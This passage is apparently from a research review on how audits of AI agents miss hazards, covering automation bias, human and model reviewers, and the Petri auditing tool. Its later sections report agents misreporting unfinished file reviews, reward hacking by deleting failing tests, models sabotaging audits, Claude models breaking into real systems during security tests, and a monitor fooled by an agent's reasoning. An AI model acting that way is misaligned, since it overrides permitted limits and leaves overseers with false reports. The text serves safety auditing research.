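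Baek and colleagues use a more detailed classification, labeling each threat by the part of the agent it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kind of agent on which researchers have tested it. An auditor could apply these labels to the calendar agent's list and look for any that never occur. For example, if every entry crosses the boundary between the agent and outside content, the list omits hazards at the boundary between the agent and its user, such as a tired user approving emails without reading them. The classification was designed for security threats, so accidents would need extra labels.

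Incident records have an advantage over catalogues because they include failures whether or not an analyst had a category for them. Shebl and colleagues' hospital records showed the omitted doses that neither team had foreseen. An auditor could start with the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and ask whether the calendar agent might do something similar. It could, since `update_event` might move a colleague's meeting. A list covering only the user's own events would miss this hazard.

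*PROBE* shows how a large record of known bugs can reveal what models miss. The best configuration of any model found only 20.8 per cent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. A panel of other models confirmed 84 per cent of the findings that matched none of the maintainers' bugs, so the models were mostly finding different bugs. They reported many local errors, such as faulty arithmetic, and relatively few cases in which the code lacked something it needed. Failure to handle a supported kind of input, for example, accounted for 18.0 per cent of the maintainers' bugs but 7.7 per cent of the models' findings.

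If the same tendency affects hazard lists, models will be better at spotting a bad rule for the calendar agent than a missing one. Bugs in code differ from hazards, so this is only a reason to check hazard lists for the tendency. The maintainers' bugs also more often depended on a particular environment or needed someone to look at the output, which suggests that reading about a system misses some problems that people find by using it.

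Records are incomplete too. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs present at the start of 2025 within five years, so their 18-month record contains less than half of that total. A new type of agent has no record, and a record of incidents with existing agents would have larger gaps than the bug record because harm often goes unreported. Bob might read about the clinic appointment and say nothing, so the next auditor would find no trace of the disclosure.

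### Which check exposes which omission

The checks overlap less than the lists they examine, so using two different checks helps a team more than repeating one. Three methods in the table come from earlier sections: STPA's slots, rule resistance and expert reference lists.

| Check | Omissions it can expose | Omissions it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | Another route to a goal, or a step along the way | Goals that nobody chose, and branches that nobody thought of |
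| Formal test of a tree | Any route in the system model that the tree lacks | People, tools and data missing from the system model |
| STPA slots | A type of unsafe action that nobody considered for a listed control action | Missing controllers, and further hazards in a slot that already has an entry |
| Model raters | Gaps that are visible in the description they receive | Gaps in that description, and blind spots shared with the generator |
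| Test systems with known or planted flaws | Kinds of flaw that a tool tends to miss | Flaws peculiar to the agent under audit, and kinds that nobody planted |
| Rule resistance | Generated cases that a benchmark's rules fail to prevent | Hazards that the generator never writes |
| Overlap between lists | Hazards that turn up in some runs but not others | Hazards that every run misses |
| Smaller questions | Hazards lost because the first answer was too short | Hazards that arise between the parts |
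| Search for missing requirements | Subjects that the specification never mentions | New combinations of familiar subjects |
| Published catalogue | Known categories with no entry | Hazards that nobody has catalogued |
| Expert reference list | Hazards that the experts noticed | Hazards that the experts also missed |
| Incident records | Failures that somebody noticed and reported | Unreported failures, and those that have yet to happen |

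## Whether human reviewers notice what a list leaves out

Most audit teams will rely on a simpler check than any of these and have somebody read the model's list before testing begins. Whether this catches omissions depends on how hard the reader still looks for other hazards after seeing the list.

Automation bias is relying on automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting the false entry about paying for a meeting room, and an omission error by approving a list that lacks the clinic email. The omission error leaves a hazard untested. Much of the evidence on people who review AI output is about commission errors, so it applies only indirectly to incomplete lists.

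### An aid that stayed silent six times

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the classic experiment, in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching a map and some gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

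The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same rates in its account of a 1999 paper by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

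Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others, because the aid helped them with the 88 events it announced correctly. Anyone looking only at the total would have called the aid a success and overlooked how much worse its users were at catching the events it missed. An audit team could make the same mistake by counting only the hazards on its finished list.

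The experiment also gives a rough check on Siddique's assumption that reviewers keep only about a tenth of their unaided ability to find what the model missed. On the six silent events, students with the aid caught 61 per cent as many as students without it (3.56 compared with 5.82). If that figure replaces the tenth in Siddique's formula, a reviewed list would cover 83 per cent of the hazards, almost as many as the 85 per cent a person finds alone.

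But the students had an easier task than a hazard reviewer. A gauge stayed in its red zone for up to ten seconds, so they only had to look at it. A reviewer has to think of the clinic email unprompted, because nothing in the list shows that it is missing. The physicians mentioned earlier had a task more like reviewing a list, and they caught a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in AI-drafted messages, a far smaller share than the students caught. The cockpit experiment is strong evidence that people check less when they have an aid, but its 61 per cent may be too optimistic for hazard lists.

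### Why people stop looking

Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. They also tend to make less effort in a group than alone, and may treat a computer as another group member or as an authority. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people hand over responsibility. Students missed more of the silent events if they felt the aid let them off-load the monitoring, or if they believed it made their responses more accurate. Both correlations were 0.44.

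The students thought the aid missed some events. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of them, when the true figure was 94 per cent. A reviewer who believes that language models make mistakes may therefore still rely on one too much.

Experience doesn't necessarily protect people either. Nearly all the pilots in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747-400 shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one. These were errors of commission rather than omission, but they show how far people can depart from a rule they say they follow.

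Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that the main problem is that people don't look at the other evidence. Seventy students read about an aircraft emergency in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. They knew how reliable each source was and made 18 choices as those reliabilities changed. With both sources in front of them, the students mostly chose the more reliable one, and their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer).

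If this carries over to hazard lists, a reviewer will probably judge the clinic hazard sensibly once somebody has written it down. This supports merging the model's list with one that a person wrote separately, because the reviewer could then assess hazards that one of the lists left out.

### People who review threats and AI failures

Security researchers have studied a task that seems closer to an audit. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat*, planned an experiment on how people validate threats and ran a pilot with 41 master's students. The students read about two routine software tasks, such as updating code stored on GitHub, and received ten possible threats for each, half of them real and half made up. Some students also had a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system, and some had to ask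 GPT-3.5 for advice.

| Help provided | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with the model accepted more real threats and more false ones. Those with both kinds of help judged only 10.7 of the 20 threats correctly, barely better than guessing. Everyone who used the model took its first answer. But each group had only about ten people, most of those with the model knew little about security, and the model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date.

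The full experiment did not confirm any benefit. Mbaka's (2025) slides, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive*, report that some extra material was no better than none, and that diagrams and language models were equivalent. They give no figures, so we can't tell from them how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

Reviewers may also misjudge what helps them. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students a mix of real and fabricated threats. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, rated data-flow diagrams more useful. But having both diagrams did not significantly improve their judgements.

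Nobody in the pilot had to find a missing threat. Even the "false negatives" were real threats that students had read and rejected. The researchers could test whether participants notice omissions by deleting some real threats from the list and asking participants to add whatever is missing.

Park and colleagues' study of shopping assistants comes closer to testing whether reviewers notice omissions, because its auditors had to look for failures themselves. The 71 auditors, all students, spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI help, in either order. On average, 14.2 per cent of an auditor's probes succeeded with help, compared with 4.0 per cent alone, and each auditor tried 3.3 attack strategies with help, compared with 2.5 alone.

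The number of failure types each auditor covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, and this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The help gave people more ways to provoke a failure, but there is little sign that it led them to look for additional types of failure, which matter more for a hazard list.

Auditors changed little of what the AI gave them to review. A model flagged failures in 275 of the 310 conversation turns in the assisted sessions, and the auditors recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. One said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

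Some of this agreement was probably commission error. Only 51 of the 310 probes counted as successful attacks, far fewer than the number of turns flagged, although the model may also have flagged failures that the probes weren't aimed at. To measure omission, someone would have to independently check the 35 unflagged turns for failures and count how many the auditors had noticed.

None of these experiments measured how often people notice that a hazard is missing from a list for a tool-using agent. The expectation that they often won't is extrapolated from the experiments on cockpits and physicians' messages.

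### Remedies that work on the wrong error

Skitka tested three remedies on another 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they must, and others also learned about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag. Adding a second person, the training or the "Verify" prompt did not significantly change that number. Teaching people about both kinds of error did reduce errors of commission, from an average of 3.84 with the ordinary training to 2.59.

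It makes sense that the prompt did not help with omissions, because "Verify" appeared beside the aid's instructions, and when the aid gave none, there was nothing to verify. A threat scope with a tick box beside each listed hazard has the same weakness, because it has no box for the clinic email.

The experiment divided 96 crews among 12 combinations of conditions, so it may have missed smaller benefits. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, and might have noticed more without them. But real reviewers are often busy too, so having a second person sign off on the same list is a doubtful safeguard.

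A second reviewer is more useful when they write a separate list. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people listing uses for a common object produced only 75 per cent as many in groups of three as when they worked alone. Asking each reviewer for a separate, signed list may avoid some of this loss.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. That finding supports having reviewers list hazards before they see the model's list, but analysing an agent takes more work than deciding on a single recommendation. A reviewer in a hurry could write down three obvious hazards and then turn to the model's list. The remedy probably depends on a serious first attempt, for example one that covers every tool the agent can use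 and every person it can affect.

Explanations are less promising. Liu and Gao also cite evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Checking is easier for false entries, but a reviewer can find omissions only by analysing the agent again. Justifying every listed hazard could even make the list look more thorough without adding anything to it.

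Making reviewers accountable has had mixed results. In one simulator study, telling some airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people already. Pilots in the study also tended to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. A reviewer's memory of having considered privacy is therefore weak evidence, and notes made during the review would be better.

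Teams can also ask reviewers directly what is missing. Skitka tried something similar by training students on the two errors and telling them to keep monitoring when the aid was silent, but the training did not reduce omissions. A more specific question, such as "Who reads what this agent writes?", might work better than a warning to stay alert, but Skitka did not test one.

### Whether a second model can do the review

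A model doesn't get bored, so a team might have one review the list instead of a person. Liu and Gao studied a similar arrangement in which models judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Each piece came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, some of which the researchers had falsified.

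A false assurance was a note that a safety check was present when it was missing. In one example, the line cited as the check only returned an error code. A false alarm was a note that a check was missing when it was there. The models could have refuted either kind of note by reading the code.

False assurances misled several of the models. One of them, deepseek-chat, found 75 per cent of the vulnerable pieces when the notes were accurate and 64 per cent when they contained false assurances. False alarms, however, raised the share of repaired pieces that it correctly cleared from 67 to 79 per cent, apparently because it searched for the check and found it. It disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers, but false assurances in only 28 per cent.

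Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any. If the pattern carries over to hazard lists, a model reviewing the calendar agent's threat scope would question a far-fetched hazard but accept a statement that "the software removes private details from emails". System documentation often contains such statements, and they are a common reason to leave a hazard off the list.

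A list that omits a hazard contains no such claim. In the experiment's closest condition, models received accurate notes about other parts of the code but none about the part that needed repair. The two models tested this way scored within about one percentage point of their accuracy without notes. The incomplete notes therefore did not distract them as the aid's silence had distracted Skitka's students.

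They were not reliable reviewers to begin with, though. Without notes, deepseek-chat found only 45 per cent of the vulnerable pieces in the full study set. A related model that reasoned before answering found 78 per cent but correctly cleared only 36 per cent of the repaired pieces.

The format of the notes may also matter. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model judged more of the code safe once it had gone through every item. This looks like an omission error. The test was small, but it is a reason not to let a model approve an STPA analysis just for having checked every slot.

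Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably improve detection. Rewording assurances as claims to be verified raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64 to 82 per cent, but on new code the gain was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes, much as Buçinca and colleagues had people do, recovered only about five percentage points.

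Checking each claim in a separate request worked better. Before giving its verdict, the model was told which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78 to 84 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

An audit team could use the same procedure to check every safeguard a threat scope assumes. But the procedure needs a written claim, so it can't reveal a hazard that no document mentions. A second model is therefore a useful extra reviewer, especially of claimed safeguards, but it can't replace someone who knows that a secretary shares the user's calendar.

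### When a list gives reviewers ideas

Over-reliance varies with the circumstances, and a well-designed review may avoid much of it. Liu and Gao mention a systematic review of automated advice to clinicians, which found that over-reliance is affected by both how the advice is presented and how much effort users put into checking it.

The way AI output is presented can affect how people review it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code that contained errors. In one version, the software highlighted the parts that other programmers had most often changed. Participants worked faster and made more targeted edits with these highlights. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned the lowest probability brought no benefit, perhaps because a model can assign low probability to something as harmless as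 a variable name.

A tool for reviewing hazard lists could similarly learn where earlier reviewers added entries and mark the same places in a new list. If reviewers often added hazards about people outside the conversation, the tool could leave a blank space under that heading. A confidence score beside each hazard would be less useful, because it would draw attention to what the model already wrote.

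Lists can also prompt people to think of new hazards, as in the Farsight study. In Park and colleagues' study, 24 auditors said the AI's suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined. Six said the suggestions had also narrowed their thinking. Probes that people wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time in sessions with AI help, compared with 4.4 per cent in sessions without it. People may have learned from the suggestions, but some may also have written their own probes only when they had a good idea.

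One auditor found the suggestions very helpful as a starting point but less useful when they already had a clear idea of what to try. This favours withholding the model's list in a hazard review until the reviewer has run out of ideas. The reviewer should then have time to search again, using the model's entries to find new hazards as well as fill gaps.

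## Whether testing the agent makes up for gaps in the list

Reviewers who leave a hazard off the list may still find it when they run the agent. Suppose an auditor model tests the calendar agent on a hundred invented users. One of them might have an awkward appointment, and the agent's email about it would reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. If such trials are easy to run, the threat scope need only be a starting point, and its omissions matter much less.

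Some results give reason to hope that testing can make up for gaps in the list. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that, in tests, Anthropic's auditing agents uncovered hidden goals and other concerning behaviour. SafeAudit also exposed many failures that existing benchmarks did not cover, although its prompt described the general kind of failure to look for.

### What Petri's auditor has to be told

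Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor receives a seed instruction, typically a paragraph about a scenario or behaviour to test. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, the auditor then invents a user, writes the target's instructions and talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. It also makes up the results of the target's tool calls and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy.

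Petri 3.0, the current version, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. An add-on called Dish can now run tests with the instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment. This matters because an auditor that makes up tool results may not reproduce a fault in the real calendar service, such as missing privacy marks.

Suppose the seed is an instruction to test whether the calendar agent announces the wrong time after moving a meeting. The auditor has good reason to invent clashing meetings but no particular reason to invent a clinic appointment. If it happens to invent one and the agent reveals it, the judge can still catch the failure, because one of its dimensions covers anything "concretely concerning or dangerous". Petri is therefore more open-ended than a fixed checklist, but the seed still influences which situations the auditor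 tests.

Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, and people can write their own. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that most of the work of writing seeds is brainstorming possible behaviours and scenarios, with help from real incidents, other research and colleagues. The seeds are in effect another list of hazards.

Petri's makers don't present the seeds as complete. When they released the tool, Anthropic said that its 111 scenarios were too few to explore many edge cases, and that using current AI systems as auditors also limited the tests. Version 2.0 added 70 more to improve the odds of finding failures that nobody had seen before. Anthropic also warned that a model's average score depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, a number it called "largely arbitrary". For example, suppose only four of 181 scenarios give an agent a chance to disclose private information, and it does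 so every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average could be as low as

4 / 181 = 0.02

which looks reassuring, although the agent failed every relevant test.

Tests can nevertheless reveal behaviour that few people would think to list. In follow-up experiments with Petri, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report their employer for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. But its researchers were already studying whistleblowing and had deliberately made the supposed wrongdoing harmless, so the auditor didn't find this behaviour through open-ended exploration.

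In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether its audit could identify three models that were trying to sabotage it. The automated auditor alone exposed only one. A human auditor's manual review supplied the evidence needed to catch the other two. Free exploration may therefore produce useful evidence that a team misses if it relies on the automated auditor's scores and report.

### How extra material changes what the auditor finds

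*Audit tools of the trade*, published in October 2026, gives the clearest evidence that an auditor's findings depend on what it is given to read. The researchers used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours: building something harmful when the request looks like ordinary work, approving a faulty code change under pressure, and reward hacking, which here meant making a project's checks pass without doing the work.

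Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, giving four pairs. Some auditors received only the standard instructions. Others could also browse a real codebase, or read transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark. The researchers planned 20 runs for each combination, and three other models judged the results. The average reward-hacking scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows:

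| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The codebase sharply lowered the scores when Grok 4.5 was the auditor. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were already near the bottom of the scale, so they could not fall much. The transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs.

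The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, so the researchers reran the test with the abstract alone, which produced most of the same rise. The abstract describes coding tasks made impossible by tests that contradict the written specification, and mentions agents that delete failing tests. Reading it gives an auditor a way to elicit cheating from an agent, even if it reveals nothing about the particular target.

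Within each pair, the target and the description of the behaviour stayed the same. A team that ran only the first test of Grok 4.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, might have concluded that the agent seldom cheated, when the auditor may have lacked a good idea for a scenario. The choice of auditor also affected the score. Without extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 1.7 with one auditor and 3.9 with the other.

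Neither kind of material consistently changed the scores for the other two behaviours. When the researchers used different seeds for reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, though a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. Anthropic had earlier found that giving an auditor real deployment materials made its tests more realistic without significantly changing the rate of reward hacking.

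It is also unclear why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have limited the auditor to a less tempting scenario, or the target may have behaved better because the project looked real. The target may also have missed chances to misbehave, as some targets did when Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic and those chances became less prominent.

The study doesn't measure how often auditors miss whole kinds of hazard, because every auditor's instructions named the behaviour it had to provoke. Researchers could measure this by planting several faults in an agent, describing only some of them to the auditor, and counting how many of the others it finds. For the calendar agent, the instructions might mention wrong meeting times but not private appointments. If auditors often fail to provoke a behaviour that their instructions mention, they will probably do worse with one that they don't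 mention, but this is an extrapolation.

An auditor's safeguards can also leave gaps. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, its provider flagged requests in the tests of harmful compliance as possible cybersecurity risks and refused them, except when the auditor had the codebase. The researchers had to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol from their analysis of harmful compliance. An audit team can at least tell from a refusal that a test didn't take place.

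### Reports that hide unfinished work

Other gaps never appear in the report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the source code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped their reviews. The researchers then compared the reports with records of which files the agents had opened.

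A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs. In 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs it falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Misleading reports among those runs |
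|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40 because it refused the three code reviews. All the files would have fit together in the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so limited context doesn't explain their omissions.

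In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of 100 files. Its report listed the areas it had covered, including "every registered HTTP route", but didn't mention the 25 files it hadn't opened. The agent also missed two of the four security flaws that the researchers had planted, even though it had read the files containing all four. Knowing about the 25 unopened files would have given a reader a reason to inspect them, but not necessarily to recheck the other 75, where the missed flaws were.

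Across all the scenarios, though, agents that falsely claimed to have opened every file missed 58 per cent of the planted flaws, while those that did open every file missed 32 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 per cent, but they had warned their readers. Claude Opus 5, for example, read 74 of 240 proofs closely and identified 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

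Such a sentence gives a reviewer somewhere to look. People often fail to search for problems that an automated aid hasn't flagged, and a report that implies full coverage gives them even less reason to look for them. If an auditor model never tests the calendar agent's emails but reports that it has "reviewed the agent's handling of meetings", a reader may assume that the emails are safe.

Splitting the work between several agents improved the reviews but made the remaining gaps harder to see. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models again, sometimes requiring them to delegate to other agents and sometimes forbidding it. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted flaws reported from 50 to 70 per cent. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 per cent, although the total number of misleading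 reports fell from about 276 to about 183.

These tasks were deliberately demanding, and the agents reviewed files rather than testing another agent, so the rates may not carry over to audits with a tool such as Petri. Missed files are also easier to detect than missed hazards, because a program can compare a folder with the agent's log and list every unopened file. An audit team could similarly require a logged test for each entry in its threat scope and have ordinary code report any entry without one. That would reveal listed hazards that the auditor skipped, but not hazards that nobody listed, because the code would have no record of them to check against the log.

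### Hazards in the test itself

A list of an agent's hazards may also omit the hazards of testing it. If the calendar agent's test environment is connected to the company's real mail server, a test for the clinic hazard could send the details to real colleagues.

A far more serious failure of this kind came to light in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. They also weren't told which systems were off limits. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems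 downloaded and ran.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In its reports, Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the four to a hazard list written by a model, so the incidents are evidence about the limits of testing in general. A team can guard against such failures by extending its hazard analysis to the test environment, much as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to the analysis tool. One hazard to list might be that the environment has internet access when everyone believes it is sealed.

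Checking the connection wouldn't always be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

The four incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's tests of the models. In its September assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It already knew of milder cases in which models took reckless actions or explained away inconvenient evidence. But it had never tested the models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

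Once Anthropic knew about this combination, it built a simulated version and had an automated auditor run it. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. This rate doesn't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because the auditor was trying to provoke harm and the environment was simulated. But it suggests that the earlier audits missed the behaviour more because they lacked the right scenario than because they couldn't provoke it.

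The original exercises exposed the hazard without anyone having to list it, but people still had to find the evidence. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The first search covered about 141,000 runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. It missed a set that included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, first for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then with Claude. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

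The reasoning of the agent under test can also mislead a model that reads the test records. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the agent's repeated statements that the environment was simulated led it to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed this reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. An audit team could have its judge score each transcript with and without the agent's reasoning, and have a person examine any transcript whose two scores differ.
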